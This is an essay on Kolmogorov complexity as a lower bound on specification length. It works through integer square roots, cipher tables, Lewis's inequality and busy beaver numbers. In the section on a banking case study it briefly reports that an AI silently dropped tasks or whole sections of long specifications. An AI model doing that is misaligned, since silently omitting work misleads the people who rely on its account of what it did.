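# How Short Can a Specification Be? Kolmogorov Complexity as a Lower Bound

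## Specifications, programs and the length of the shortest description

A formal specification is a statement of what a program must do, written in a language precise enough for a machine to process. Most software has none, and programmers work from prose, tests and conversation instead. For verified software, engineers write a specification alongside the program and then prove mathematically that the program meets it on every possible input. A proof checker, usually a fairly small program itself, checks each step of the proof, so nobody has to read the proof or the program to trust the program. A person still has to read the specification, because no checker can determine whether it captures what its writers wanted. Its length therefore matters, since a careful reader can fully understand ten lines in an afternoon but may never fully understand a hundred thousand.

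The integer square root makes a convenient example. For a natural number x it is the largest whole number whose square does not exceed x, so the integer square root of 10 is 3. A specification for it fits on one line:

S(x, y): y² ≤ x and x < (y + 1)²

Here x is the input and y is a proposed output. S(10, 3) holds because 9 ≤ 10 < 16. S(10, 2) fails because 10 is not less than 9, and S(10, 4) fails because 16 exceeds 10. The formula gives no method for finding y.

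An implementation is a program that finds y. One implementation counts upwards from zero until the next square would be too large. Another repeatedly halves the range of candidates. A third uses Newton's method, which starts from a guess that is too high and repeatedly averages it with x divided by the guess. For a 64-bit input, the first can take more than four billion steps and the second needs about 32. All three return the same answers, so they have the same behaviour, which here means the function from inputs to outputs that a program computes. Running time and memory use are not part of it.

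The formula S is an exact specification, meaning that it allows one output for each input. The intervals from y² up to but not including (y + 1)² cover the natural numbers without overlapping (0, 1 to 3, 4 to 8, and so on), so every x falls into exactly one of them. A loose specification allows several outputs for some inputs. Suppose the requirement were only that y differ from the true square root by less than 1. Then 3 and 4 would both be allowed for the input 10, while 9 would still have 3 as its only answer. Of the hundred inputs from 0 to 99, ninety are not perfect squares and allow two outputs each, which gives 2⁹⁰ different behaviours on that range. One of them always rounds down. Others round up and down in no pattern, and a programmer could hide a 90-bit message in the choices.

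A specification can also be too loose. If the writer of S forgets its second half and keeps only y² ≤ x, a program that always outputs 0 is correct.

Many useful programs, such as editors and operating systems, receive inputs for as long as they run, and the same keystroke can have different effects at different times. The definition of behaviour still applies if we take the input to be the whole history of what the program has received so far. For example, a calculator that adds each new number to a running total and displays the integer square root of the total maps the history (4) to 2, (4, 5) to 3 and (4, 5, 7) to 4. The total it keeps in memory summarises the history, but another program could compute the same function by storing every number and adding them all up each time. Clock readings and random bits can also count as inputs. S(x, y) then covers interactive programs, with x standing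 for a history.

### Measuring a description

Asking how short a specification can be requires a measure of how much there is to specify. The size of a table of inputs and outputs is a poor measure, because a table of the integer square roots of all 64-bit numbers would take about 6 × 10²⁰ bits, but a one-line loop can generate it.

Ray Solomonoff, Andrei Kolmogorov and Gregory Chaitin independently proposed a better measure in the 1960s. The Kolmogorov complexity of an object, written K, is the length in bits of the shortest program that produces the object and then halts. Grünwald and Vitányi (2008), in *Algorithmic Information Theory*, illustrate it with a string of 10,000 ones. A short loop prints the string, and besides the loop's fixed text the program needs only the number 10,000, which takes about 14 bits. The digits of π go on forever and look random, but a short program can generate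 them too. Unlike Claude Shannon's entropy, which is an average over a random source, K is defined for an individual object. K also applies to behaviours, where it is the length of the shortest program that gives the right output for every input.

A program needs a language, and the same object may have a shorter program in one language than in another. The invariance theorem limits how much this can matter. Take two universal languages A and B, meaning general-purpose languages in which one can write any program at all. In A, write an interpreter for B, which is a program that reads any B program and carries it out. Call its length c. If p is the shortest B program for some object, then the interpreter followed by p is an A program for the same object, and its length is c plus the length of p. So K measured in A is at most K measured in B plus c. Exchanging the languages gives the same inequality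 the other way round, with the length of an interpreter for A written in B. The two measures therefore never differ by more than the longer of the two interpreters, whatever the object is. (There is one technical condition: the interpreter must be able to detect where p ends, so programs have to mark their own endings.)

The length c is an additive constant. Grünwald and Vitányi (2004), in *Shannon Information and Kolmogorov Complexity*, explain this as the length of a fixed program that does not depend on any variable in the formula where it appears. Such a constant matters little when objects are large but can outweigh everything else when they are small. It also allows cheating, because someone could design a language in which the single letter Q prints a certain table of ten million bits. The table has almost no complexity in that language, but any interpreter for the language must contain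 the table, so c grows by ten million bits. Fixing the language before looking at the object rules this out.

The conditional complexity K(a | b) is the length of the shortest program that produces a when given b. Suppose b is a table that pairs each input with a different output, and a is the inverse table, which maps each output back to its input. Then K(a | b) is very small however irregular the table is, because a short program can swap the columns.

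Every object can be described by a program that contains it verbatim and prints it. For an n-bit object, this program needs n bits plus a little more to mark where the data ends. With the standard code that Grünwald and Vitányi use, the overhead for 2,048 bits of data is 23 bits. A counting argument shows that most objects have no description much shorter than this.

A table that assigns an 8-bit output to each 8-bit input has 256 entries of 8 bits, or 2,048 bits in all, so there are 2²⁰⁴⁸ such tables. There is one description of length zero, two of length one, four of length two, and so on up to 2²⁰²⁷ of length 2,027, which makes 2²⁰²⁸ − 1 descriptions shorter than 2,028 bits. Each description produces at most one table, so the fraction of tables with a description that short is below 2²⁰²⁸ / 2²⁰⁴⁸, or 2⁻²⁰. This means that fewer than one table in a million can be shortened by more than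 20 bits. The fraction that compresses to under half its size is below 2⁻¹⁰²⁴, which is less than 10⁻³⁰⁸.

The argument's great strength is that it makes no assumption about the language, but it does not show that any particular table is incompressible. A program that produces a table proves that K is at most the program's length. Failure to find a shorter program does not prove that none exists, and no general procedure computes K.

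### Three tables of 2,048 bits

Three cryptographic tables of exactly this size, all published by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) or its predecessor, look equally random to the eye.

The Advanced Encryption Standard (AES), the cipher that protects much of the world's internet traffic, uses an "S-box" that replaces each byte of data with another byte. NIST's *Advanced Encryption Standard (AES)* prints all 256 substitutions and also defines them by a two-step rule. The first step treats the byte as an element of a finite field, a number system with 256 members and its own multiplication, and replaces it with its multiplicative inverse (zero stays zero). The second step adds each bit of the result, modulo 2, to four of its other bits and to one bit of the constant 01100011.

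The rule gives the correct entry for the hexadecimal byte 53. The byte's inverse in the field is ca, and the second step turns ca into ed, which matches row 5, column 3 of the printed table. A Python program of about 160 characters can follow the rule for all 256 bytes, and at 8 bits a character that is under 1,300 bits. Part of the saving is possible for any table that never repeats an output, since there are 256 factorial such tables and about 1,684 bits are enough to identify one. The AES program is shorter than that, so the rule captures more of the table's structure than its reversibility.

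The second table is a list of sixty-four 32-bit constants in SHA-256, a hash function, which condenses a message of almost any length into a 256-bit fingerprint. NIST gives their origin in its standard for the SHA family: they are the first 32 bits of the fractional parts of the cube roots of the first sixty-four primes. The cube root of 2 is 1.25992…, and its fractional part multiplied by 2³² and rounded down is 1,116,352,408, in hexadecimal 428a2f98. That is the first constant on the list. Two lines of Python print them all, in decimal:

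```
for n in range(2,312):
 if all(n%d for d in range(2,n)):print(int(n**(1/3)*2**32)%2**32)
```

These lines come to 88 characters, or about 700 bits. They are this short partly because Python has exponentiation built in. Debian's *shadata.c*, a C program that does the same job, is 1,089 bytes long, or 8,712 bits, which is more than four times the size of the table it prints. It uses the same method; an older copy on Launchpad, a site that hosts source code, takes each cube root, discards the whole part and scales up the rest. It is longer partly because the sixty-four primes are typed out by hand and the code is written for human readers. The difference between the two programs illustrates the effect of the additive constant at this scale, where the K of one small table is meaningful only relative to one language. A full table from 16 bits to 16 bits has 1,048,576 bits, so a difference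 of a few thousand would hardly matter there.

The third table comes from the Data Encryption Standard (DES), which an IBM team designed around 1974 and which became a US national standard in 1977. DES has eight S-boxes, each with 64 entries of 4 bits, so the total is again 2,048 bits. NIST's *Data Encryption Standard (DES)* (1999) lists all eight in an appendix as the "recommended set" and gives no rule that generates them.

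For years people suspected that the unexplained numbers concealed a trap door. Coppersmith (1994), who helped design the S-boxes, reported in *The Data Encryption Standard (DES) and its strength against attacks* that the team already knew of differential cryptanalysis, an attack that compares the encryptions of pairs of messages with a chosen difference between them. The team chose the boxes to resist this attack and kept its criteria secret because publishing them would have revealed it.

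Those criteria show that the tables are less random than they look. One requires each row of sixteen entries to contain every number from 0 to 15 exactly once. Picking out one such arrangement takes about 44.25 bits, so 1,416 bits identify all 32 rows. In *DES S-box Generator*, De Meyer and Vaudenay enumerated every row that meets four of the conditions following from Coppersmith's list and sorted the results by their resistance to two kinds of attack. All 32 rows of the real DES fall into classes that together contain 3,170,304 arrangements, which reduces the description to about 21.6 bits a row, or 691 bits in total. *Extended Analysis of DES S-boxes* mentions a 1982 book's claim that the designers also chose boxes that need a minimum of logic to build, which would be a further regularity.

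None of these figures includes the program that turns the bits back into tables. The 1,416-bit version saves 632 bits, so its decoder must fit into 79 characters for there to be any gain. The 691-bit version leaves room for about 170 characters, but its decoder would have to generate the candidate rows and test them against the criteria. That is tight, though perhaps possible in a terse language. Either way, nobody has published an explanation for the several hundred bits of choice that remain. De Meyer and Vaudenay call the designers' method of generating the boxes a mystery.

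Coppersmith's criteria are a loose specification for sets of S-boxes. De Meyer and Vaudenay wrote a program that produces a new set satisfying all of them in roughly a minute. Any of these sets might do for a person who wants a strong cipher. But a bank that has to decrypt messages from another bank's DES machine needs the exact 1977 boxes, and a specification that singles them out is much longer than one that accepts any good set.

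AES software often stores the S-box as a table, even though the formula is shorter, because looking up a byte is faster than computing an inverse. DES software stores its S-boxes because no one has published a short formula for computing them. The tables for each cipher take 256 bytes if DES packs its entries tightly, but the specification needs the full table only for DES.

Fred Brooks, who had managed the development of IBM's OS/360 operating system, drew a similar line informally in his 1986 essay "No Silver Bullet". He separated the essential difficulties of software, which lie in the concepts a program has to embody, from the accidental ones, which come from the tools and languages of the day, and argued that better tools can remove only the accidental ones. Brooks was thinking of human effort rather than bits, and he counted algorithms as part of the essence. Kolmogorov complexity draws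 the line differently. The three square-root programs have the same behaviour and therefore the same K, so on this measure anything the two cleverer ones contain beyond the shortest program for that behaviour is accidental, even if it is ingenious.

A specification can leave out everything accidental in this sense. If it can leave out nothing more, then the information in the intended behaviour sets a minimum length for the text a person must read, and a specification can be much shorter than its implementation only where the implementation contains code for speed or is longer than it needs to be.

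## Why a checkable specification cannot be shorter than the simplest program that meets it

If a computer can check whether a proposed output meets a specification, a program can find an acceptable output by trying every possibility until one passes, even if the specification gives no method for finding it. This program is only slightly longer than the specification. So a behaviour with a short checkable specification must also have a short program.

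The argument requires a checkable specification, meaning that some program can decide, for any x and y, whether S(x, y) holds. The square-root formula is checkable because testing a pair of numbers takes a little arithmetic and two comparisons.

### The search program

For an input x, the search program sets y to 0 and checks S(x, y). If S holds, the program returns y. Otherwise it adds 1 to y and checks again. With the square-root formula and the input 10, the search goes as follows:

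| y | y² ≤ 10 | 10 < (y + 1)² | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 ≤ 10, true | 10 < 1, false | try 1 |
| 1 | 1 ≤ 10, true | 10 < 4, false | try 2 |
| 2 | 4 ≤ 10, true | 10 < 9, false | try 3 |
| 3 | 9 ≤ 10, true | 10 < 16, true | return 3 |

In Python the program looks like this:

```
def f(x):
 y=0
 while not(y*y<=x<(y+1)**2):y+=1
 return y
```

The program has 57 characters, and the specification takes up 15 of them. The other 42 have nothing to do with square roots, so if we replace the specification with `y**3<=x<(y+1)**3`, the program finds cube roots. The outputs don't have to be numbers either, because every output of a computer is a string of bits, and a program can go through all the strings in order of length.

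Now for the proof. Suppose that S is checkable and that every input has at least one acceptable output. Write |S| for the length of S in bits, and k for the length of everything else in the search program, including any code that it needs to evaluate S. Whatever the input, the search reaches an acceptable output after finitely many candidates, and each check along the way finishes, so the program halts. The output it returns has passed the check. The program therefore computes a behaviour that S allows, and its length is |S| + k. The shortest program for that behaviour can't be longer than this one, so

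K(behaviour of the search program) ≤ |S| + k

An exact specification allows only one behaviour, so it is at least as long as the shortest program for that behaviour, minus a constant k. The constant may depend on the notation, since an unusual notation needs a longer evaluator, but for a fixed notation it is the same for every specification.

The search is usually far too slow to be of any use. K ignores running time, so this makes no difference to the proof.

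Searching upwards from zero is much older than Kolmogorov complexity. Logicians who study computable functions call it minimisation. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Recursive Functions* mention that some authors apply it only to "regular" functions g(x, y), which are defined for all arguments and have, for every x, some y with g(x, y) = 0. If g is 0 when S holds and 1 when S fails, these are the two conditions the proof places on S.

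Lean, a programming language and proof assistant, has a ready-made search function called `Nat.find` in its mathematical library, Mathlib. Given a property that a program can decide and a proof that some natural number has it, `Nat.find` returns the smallest such number, along with a proof that this number has the property. LeanSearch's *Nat.find and Nat.findGreatest* reproduces the source code, which is about ten lines long, and several of those lines only keep track of the proof that all smaller numbers fail. So anyone who can prove in Lean that a checkable specification always has an acceptable output gets a verified implementation with almost no further work, although it will normally be too slow to be useful.

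J. P. Lewis, in *Formally Unsolvable Problems in Software Engineering*, a draft whose newest reference dates from June 1997, applied the search to formal specifications. He wrote AC, for algorithmic complexity, where other authors write K. If A is a program and S is a specification that fully determines what A should do, then a small program of complexity k can query S exhaustively until it finds the right output. Hence

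AC(S) + k ≥ AC(A)

Hutter (2002), in *The Fastest and Shortest Algorithm for All Well-Defined Problems*, distinguishes the complexity of a function from the complexity of the text of a particular program that computes it. The text can be more complex because it may include material with no effect on the function, such as code that never runs. Pasting a million random bits into a comment in a square-root program raises the complexity of the text by about a million bits but leaves the specification unchanged. Lewis's inequality therefore holds only if A stands for the program's behaviour, not its text. He evidently meant the behaviour, since he refers to a minimal program for the task.

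### Exact specifications

The search program shows that a specification can't be much shorter than the shortest program. For exact specifications it needn't be much longer either. Take the shortest program p for a behaviour f, and let the specification be "y = p(x)". To check a proposed output, run p on x and compare. The check always finishes because p always halts, so this is a checkable specification, and its length is that of p plus a small constant c for the comparison. If S* is the shortest checkable specification of f, then

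K(f) − k ≤ |S*| ≤ K(f) + c

In the square-root example, converting the specification into a program added 42 characters. Converting the program back into a specification means adding a line such as `y==f(x)` below it, which takes 8 characters including the line break. Repeating these conversions would only make the text longer.

The specification "y = p(x)" can be reasonable if p is a simple, slow program that a person can read. An engineer can then write a fast program and prove that it always gives the same answers as p.

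The earlier counting argument about 2,048-bit tables applies to exact specifications as well as programs, so in any fixed notation almost no table has an exact specification much shorter than itself. This argument needs no search, but it only limits how many tables have short specifications, whereas the search program gives a bound for each behaviour separately.

Programmers have an informal version of the two-sided result. In *A sufficiently detailed spec is code* (Haskell for all, 2026), Gabriella Gonzalez argues that a document precise enough to reliably generate a working program has to become code, or something very like it. Her example is Symphony, a system for managing coding agents, which OpenAI published with a long prose specification. The specification lists database fields, gives the formula for the delay between retries and includes whole algorithms in pseudocode. Even so, when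 Gonzalez asked Claude Code to build Symphony from it in Haskell, the result had several bugs, and after these were fixed it still made no progress on a simple test task.

She is right about exact specifications, as long as "code" means the shortest program and we ignore a constant. The Symphony document is about a sixth of the size of the Elixir implementation that accompanies it. This doesn't conflict with the two-sided result, because nobody claims the Elixir code is as short as possible, and no program can check an output against a prose document.

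### Loose specifications

Another post, *A sufficiently comprehensive spec is not (necessarily) code*, takes the opposite side. A specification corresponds to a set of possible implementations, and a piece of code is one member of the set, so the two are different things whenever the set has more than one member. Someone who asks for a tool to convert miles to kilometres may not care whether it multiplies by 1.6, 1.61 or 1.609. In that case the request is already detailed enough, even though it leaves the conversion factor open. (The post excludes bad-faith implementations, such as a converter that also mines cryptocurrency.)

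Both posts are largely right, because Gonzalez is thinking of a specification that fixes everything and the other post of one that doesn't. The lower bound has to change slightly to cover the loose kind. Consider a specification with many acceptable answers:

S(x, y): y is prime and y > x

For the input 10, the search program rejects everything up to 10 and returns 11. In general, it returns the next prime after x. But 13 and 101 are also acceptable outputs for 10, so a programmer could hide a message in the choices here too. For example, a million random bits could decide, for each input in turn, whether the program returns the next prime or the one after that. The complexity of this behaviour is at least about a million bits, while the specification is one line long.

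The bound therefore can't hold for every behaviour that a loose specification allows. It holds for the simplest acceptable behaviour, the one with the lowest Kolmogorov complexity. The search program computes one acceptable behaviour with a program of length |S| + k, and the simplest can't be more complex than that:

K(simplest acceptable behaviour) ≤ K(behaviour of the search program) ≤ |S| + k

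The simplest behaviour that meets a specification may be very different from the one the search finds. Suppose a factory makes a thousand kinds of part, each with its own minimum thickness between 0 and 255 millimetres, with no pattern among the minimums. The specification is that y must be at least the number in the table for part x, so it must include a table of 8,000 bits. The search program counts up from zero and stops at the first thickness that meets the specification, which is exactly the number in the table. But the Python program `lambda x:255`, which is 12 characters or 96 bits long, also meets the specification, by making every part 255 millimetres thick.

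Here the specification is more than eighty times as long as an implementation. It can't be made much shorter without changing the requirement, because anyone can recover the table from it by finding the smallest thickness it accepts for each part. So the upper half of the two-sided result fails for loose specifications, which can be far longer than the simplest program that meets them.

A specification can also be longer than its program simply because it is badly written. One of Lewis's examples is a function of two 32-bit integers written out as a table, which has 2⁶⁴ entries. If the function is addition, a program for it takes one line, and a shorter exact specification exists.

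### What the proof assumes

The proof assumes that every input has an acceptable output. The specification "y² = x" violates this assumption. No whole number squares to 10, so the search runs forever on that input. The usual remedy is to constrain the output only for inputs that matter, as in "if x is a perfect square, then y² = x". When x is 10, this condition is true for every y, so the search returns 0.

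The problem is subtler for interactive programs. Lewis (2001), in *Large Limits to Software Estimation*, counts a program's stored state as an extra argument and points out that a recording can replace the human user without changing the program or its behaviour. This treats the input as a history, which works well if the specification relates each output only to the inputs so far, but many specifications also mention earlier outputs.

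Suppose a program books seats on a plane with two seats, and only seat 1 is by the window. At most one of the two passengers insists on the window, and the specification requires each passenger to get a free seat that suits them. If the first passenger will take either seat, the search assigns seat 1 because it is the first acceptable answer. A second passenger who insists on the window then has no suitable seat, even though a program that saves the window seat would always meet the specification. So histories need a stronger assumption, that an acceptable output remains available after any acceptable outputs the search has already chosen. In this example, adding a few words to the specification about saving the window seat would be enough.

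Checkability is the assumption most likely to fail in practice. We can check "y is prime" because the search for divisors covers only the numbers below y, so it ends. But for the specification "y is 1 if some even number greater than x is not the sum of two primes, and 0 otherwise", confirming directly that 0 is right would require testing infinitely many even numbers.

Verification languages allow statements of this sort, and their tools generally don't require specifications to be executable. In Verus, a verifier for Rust programs, specifications are logical predicates that users normally can't run on concrete inputs. *Verus-SpecGym* (2026), a test environment for AI agents that write such specifications, extends a Verus feature that compiles them into executable checks so that they can be tested on examples. If a specification compiles, the proof applies and the compiler counts towards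 k. If it can't be compiled, the search program has no check to run. Some specifications even define behaviours that no program can compute.

The third assumption is that |S| includes the definitions that S uses. "y = AES(x)" is ten characters long, but only because it leaves out the definition of the cipher. Proof assistants come with large libraries, so a specification in Lean can be short in the same way. The proof still works if the search program gets the library for free as well. If L is the library, the result is

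K(simplest acceptable behaviour | L) ≤ |S| + k

This statement is weaker because it concerns only what the library doesn't already contain. It is a mistake to count the library as part of the program but not of the specification.

The last assumption is that k is small compared with the lengths at issue. Its size depends on the notation. A specification of ten 40-character lines has 400 characters. If it is a Python expression, the search adds 42 more, so the behaviour has a program of at most 442 characters, which is an informative bound. If the specification is in a language that needs its own interpreter, k includes the interpreter too. Lewis's illustrative size for an interpreter is 200K bytes, which raises the bound to about 200,400 bytes, or some 5,000 lines, almost all of it due to the interpreter rather than the specification.

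A specification language might have sorting, calendars and regular expressions built in, so ten lines could describe something that takes thousands of lines in a bare programming language. The bound is therefore useful only when the specification is much longer than the interpreter, or when the specification and the program share a language.

### Is a specification as hard to trust as its program?

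Lewis was more concerned with whether a specification can be trusted than with its length. He asked how anyone can know that a specification is correct if it is about as complex as the program. If a program is so complicated that its correctness isn't evident, the same may be true of its specification. This argument supports one of the draft's three main claims, that program correctness "cannot be objectively determined".

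Lewis dropped both the claim and the inequality from the paper he published in 2001. That paper's four claims are about estimating program size, development time and productivity, and the impossibility of a general estimator that is accurate to within a fixed bound. Lewis still includes the inequality in a supplementary web page, *Mathematical Limits to Software Estimation*, as an additional and "somewhat weaker" claim. He says there that the published paper was a shortened version of the draft he put on the internet in 1997.

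*R&D Meets Production*, Lewis's slides for a talk at Disney, overstates the claim by replacing the inequality with C(S) ≈ C(P), meaning that a specification and any program proved to meet it are about equally complex. Lewis cites programming benchmarks by Tom DeMarco and Timothy Lister in which programs in the same language, written to the same specification, varied tenfold in size. Size isn't Kolmogorov complexity, but it is hard to believe that one specification was about as complex as every one of those programs. The approximate equality holds for an exact specification and a program if both are as short as possible, and there is no reason to expect it otherwise.

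The inference about trust has the same weakness. Someone who reads a specification to avoid reading the code needs to compare its length with that of the code that actually runs. That code may be many times longer than the shortest program with the same behaviour, and the inequality sets no upper limit on how much longer. For the integer square root, a reviewer can check a one-line specification and accept Newton's method, or any cleverer algorithm, without understanding how it works.

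Length is also a poor guide to how easily a person can understand a specification. If we compress a hundred-page specification and attach the decompressor, the result is equally exact and probably much shorter, but nobody can read it. The shortest specification of a complicated behaviour is likely to be at least as hard to read, so a specification that people can review will usually be much longer than the lower bound. However, two texts with the same information can differ greatly in how hard it is to spot a mistake.

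Lewis concedes much of this on the web page. He says a person may fully understand the specification without understanding the code, or the other way round, and that having both may help with each. He also remarks that people seem able to fully understand only a page or two of code, while arguments like his apply only to much larger programs because of the constants involved. So the inequality does not apply to the specifications that people are best able to check. His case for doubting the larger ones rests more on the work of the computer scientist Peter Naur, who found that people caught fewer errors with formal specifications than with informal ones, and who collected errors in published proofs only a page or two long.

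The worry is sound whether or not we accept the inequality. *Isomorphism Is Not Enough* (2026) describes an audit of CLEVER, a benchmark that tests whether AI systems can write verified programs in Lean. The audit flagged 80 of the benchmark's reference entries as faulty and found 4 more tasks that were impossible because of parts the solver wasn't allowed to change. The people who built CLEVER reviewed and accepted every finding. The tasks are small compared with real software and experts wrote the specifications, so even a short specification can be wrong. But people and AI agents found these errors by examining the specifications closely, which is easier when the specifications are short.

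Lewis also added a proviso about formal methods, the practice of writing specifications in a formal notation before or alongside the program. He noted that such a specification usually leaves much of the program's behaviour open, so a proof that the program meets it doesn't guarantee that the program is correct. If the specification is complete enough to turn into a working program, it is in effect a program in a high-level language, and we still have to ask whether that program is correct. He added that this can still be a real gain, since the high-level text is presumably easier to write, understand and change. On the web page he says that his argument doesn't rule out proofs of particular, incomplete properties.

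Engineers often settle for proving properties that specify only part of a program's behavior. In *Trust the Spec, Not the Code* (2026), a case study of AI-generated online banking software, the developers reviewed the specification and relied on a proof of one conservation invariant, and nobody read the code line by line. The invariant is a condition that must hold at every stage, presumably that transfers neither create nor destroy money. When the developers added scheduled transfers to the original one-time transfers, the code grew substantially, but the invariant and its proof did not change.

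This invariant is consistent with the lower bound because it is very loose. A program that refuses every transfer also conserves money, and it is about as simple as a program can be, so the bound for the invariant alone is close to zero however many features the bank adds. The rest of the specification described what the transfers should do, and the case study is less reassuring about that part. The software counted as correct if the logged output of simulations showed the expected behaviour, and once specifications grew past a few pages, the AI sometimes silently dropped tasks or whole sections.

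## Specifications that define what no program can compute

When a specification quantifies over infinitely many cases, the search program may have no check that always finishes. The lower bound can then fail by any margin. The standard example is the busy beaver function, which Tibor Radó introduced in 1962.

A Turing machine is a minimal model of a computer. It has a tape divided into cells, a head that reads one cell at a time, a finite number of states and a table of rules. For each state and each symbol under the head, the table gives the symbol to write, the direction to move and the next state, or tells the machine to halt. The machines in Radó's problem use only the symbols 0 and 1 and start on a tape full of zeros, so an n-state machine has 2n rules. Some of these machines halt and others run forever. BB(n) is the largest number of steps that any halting n-state machine takes:

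B(n, y): some n-state machine halts after exactly y steps, and no n-state machine halts after more than y steps

For each n, exactly one y fits, so B is an exact specification. B is short even with a definition of Turing machines included, and the same text covers every n. A program can check the first half by running each of the finitely many n-state machines for y steps. The second half is about all later steps, so running the machines for longer cannot confirm it.

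No program computes BB(n) for every n. If one did, we could find out whether a given n-state machine halts by running it for BB(n) steps, because a machine still running after that never halts. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no program can decide this for all machines.

Each single value, on the other hand, is just a number, and some program prints it. To see how long that program must be, suppose it has l bits. A Turing machine can store those bits in l states, each of which writes one bit on the tape and moves on. A fixed number of further states, say u, can run the program and then count down from its output to zero. The whole machine has l + u states, and it halts after more than BB(n) steps. So l + u must be greater than n, since otherwise an n-state machine would beat the n-state record. Hence

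K(BB(n)) > n − u

The specification "y = BB(n)" consists of the fixed text of B plus the number n, which takes about log₂ n bits. When n is a million, it adds 20 bits to the fixed text, while the shortest program that prints BB(n) is about a million bits long. The lower bound fails here, and the gap between the two lengths grows without limit as n grows.

### The values so far

| n | BB(n) |
|---|---|
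| 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 6 |
| 3 | 21 |
| 4 | 107 |
| 5 | 47,176,870 |
| 6 | more than 10↑↑10↑↑10↑↑8 |

The value for five states was a conjecture until 2024, when an online collaboration called the Busy Beaver Challenge proved it in the proof assistant Coq, now called Rocq. *Determination of the fifth Busy Beaver value* (Blanchard, Briggs et al., 2025) describes the proof. There are about 16.7 trillion five-state machines, and an enumeration that skips redundant ones leaves 181,385,789. General methods settled all but 13 of these, which needed individual proofs of non-halting, one of them almost 7,000 lines of Coq. The program `print(47176870)` outputs the value and is only 15 characters long, so n = 5 is not a counterexample to the bound.

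For six states, only a lower limit is known, which a contributor called mxdys found in June 2025. The number 10↑↑8 is a tower of eight tens, each the exponent of the one below. Its value is the height of a second tower of tens, whose value is the height of a third, and this third tower is the limit. Quanta Magazine (2025) explained that even the much smaller 2022 record could not be written out in decimal with one digit on every atom in the universe. However, the size of such a number is a poor guide to its complexity. The rule table of the current record holder takes about 56 bits, and a program needs only that table and a short simulator to define the number of steps.

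BusyBeaverWiki's *BB(6)* counts 1,303 six-state machines that were still undecided on 30 October 2026. Whether one of them, Antihydra, halts depends on how a certain sequence of numbers behaves. This question resembles the unsolved Collatz problem of whether repeatedly halving even numbers, and tripling odd ones and adding one, always leads to 1.

Larger machines can encode famous problems. According to Blanchard and colleagues, a 25-state machine can search for an even number greater than 2 that is not the sum of two primes, and halt if it finds one. A proof of the value of BB(25) would therefore, in principle, settle Goldbach's conjecture.

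Some busy beaver values can't be proved in Zermelo–Fraenkel set theory (ZF), the usual foundation for mathematics. A machine can go through all possible proofs in ZF and halt if one of them proves that 0 = 1. If ZF is consistent, the machine never halts, but by Gödel's second incompleteness theorem ZF can't prove this. ZF also can't prove the busy beaver value for machines of that size, because a proof that the machine is still running after that many steps would then show that it never halts.

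In *A Relatively Small Turing Machine Whose Behavior Is Independent of Set Theory*, Yedidia and Aaronson (2016) built the first explicit machine whose behaviour ZFC can't settle. It has 7,910 states and tests a combinatorial statement instead of listing proofs. By August 2025 the record was 432 states. Between 11 and 21 October 2026, four people reduced it to 215, three of them with help from ChatGPT or Claude (BusyBeaverWiki, *Logical independence*). The 215-state result has a proof in Rocq. The smallest n for which ZF can't determine BB(n) therefore lies between 6 and 215, and the same range holds for ZFC because the axiom of choice makes no difference. Aaronson conjectures that this n is at most 20.

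In a post quoting the busy beaver newsletter, theHigherGeometer (2026) described a later 192-state machine that halts only if a different set theory, New Foundations, is inconsistent. That theory is weaker than ZF, so the figure for ZF is still 215 states.

### Complexity with an oracle

The lower bound holds for specifications like B if we also give the search program a halting oracle, an imaginary subroutine that determines whether any given program halts on any given input. K′ is the length of the shortest program that produces an object or computes a behaviour when it may call this oracle.

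With the oracle, a program can check both halves of B(n, y). It tests the first half as before. For the second half, it writes a small program that runs all the n-state machines side by side and stops as soon as one of them halts after more than y steps. It then asks the oracle whether this program halts. If the answer is no, y is a correct upper limit. The search over y works as it did for the square root, and the same proof gives K′(BB) ≤ |B| + k. BB(1,000,000) therefore has a complexity of about a million bits or more without the oracle, but only about 20 bits plus a constant with it.

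One oracle is enough for any specification with a single kind of unbounded quantifier ("for every z" or "there is a z") in front of a checkable condition. When the two kinds alternate, one oracle no longer suffices. For example, "y is 1 if program x halts on every input, and 0 otherwise" says that for every input there is a number of steps after which x stops. Checking this specification in general requires a second oracle, for the halting of programs that can call the first. Each further alternation adds a level. Shen sorts mathematical problems in the same way in *Universal statements and Kolmogorov complexity*. Fermat's last theorem and the Riemann hypothesis belong to the first level, because each can be expressed as the claim that a particular program never halts. The conjecture that there are infinitely many twin primes belongs to the second.

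So the length of a specification with j alternating layers limits the complexity of what it defines, relative to the oracle at level j. Specifications that quantify over arbitrary infinite sets, as set theory allows, can go beyond every finite level. Nobody can build even the first oracle, so a specification that is short only in this sense may be unambiguous and still describe something no engineer can deliver.

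### Gaps that no computable function can limit

Equally extreme size differences occur between descriptions that are all checkable. A context-free grammar is a set of rules for building strings, of the kind used to define the syntax of programming languages. A finite automaton is a program with fixed memory that reads a string once and accepts or rejects it. In "Economy of Description by Automata, Grammars, and Formal Systems" (1971), Albert Meyer and Michael Fischer proved that for every computable function f, there are infinitely many sizes n for which some grammar of size n describes a set of strings that a finite automaton can recognise, but only with more than f(n) states.

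Busy beavers show how much larger an automaton can be than a grammar for the same set. The complete transcript of the n-state machine that runs for BB(n) steps lists the contents of the tape after each step, with every second entry reversed. A small grammar can generate every string except this transcript, because any other string has a wrong beginning, a wrong end or an error between two neighbouring entries, and a grammar can describe each kind of mistake without containing the transcript. An automaton for the same set needs at least as many states as the transcript has symbols, which is more than BB(n). If it had fewer, it would enter some state twice while reading the transcript, and cutting out the stretch in between would give a second rejected string.

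BB(n) exceeds every computable function infinitely often. If a computable function bounded BB(n) for all sufficiently large n, we could use it to compute how long to wait for a machine to halt. Meyer and Fischer's result follows because the size of the grammar is computable from n.

Juris Hartmanis gave simpler proofs of several results of this type in "On the Succinctness of Different Representations of Languages" (1980) and studied descriptions that include a formal proof that a simpler equivalent exists. Such a proof makes no difference in the transcript example. It is easy to prove that some finite automaton works, because the set is either all strings or all strings but one, but the automaton is still enormous.

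Martin Kutrib's survey "The Phenomenon of Non-Recursive Trade-Offs" (2005) sets out the general pattern. Suppose we can turn any machine M into a description D, in a richer language, that has an equivalent in a poorer language exactly when M halts. Suppose also that a program can decide whether any description in either language accepts a given string. If a computable function f limited the increase in size, so that the smallest equivalent of D had size at most f(|D|), we could list the finitely many descriptions in the poorer language up to that size and wait for each to disagree with D on some string. Once all had disagreed, we would know that M never halts. No program can confirm this for every machine that runs forever, so f doesn't exist.

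The lower bound holds in all these examples. A parser together with the grammar is a short program with the same behaviour. The automaton is long because its memory can't grow with the input.

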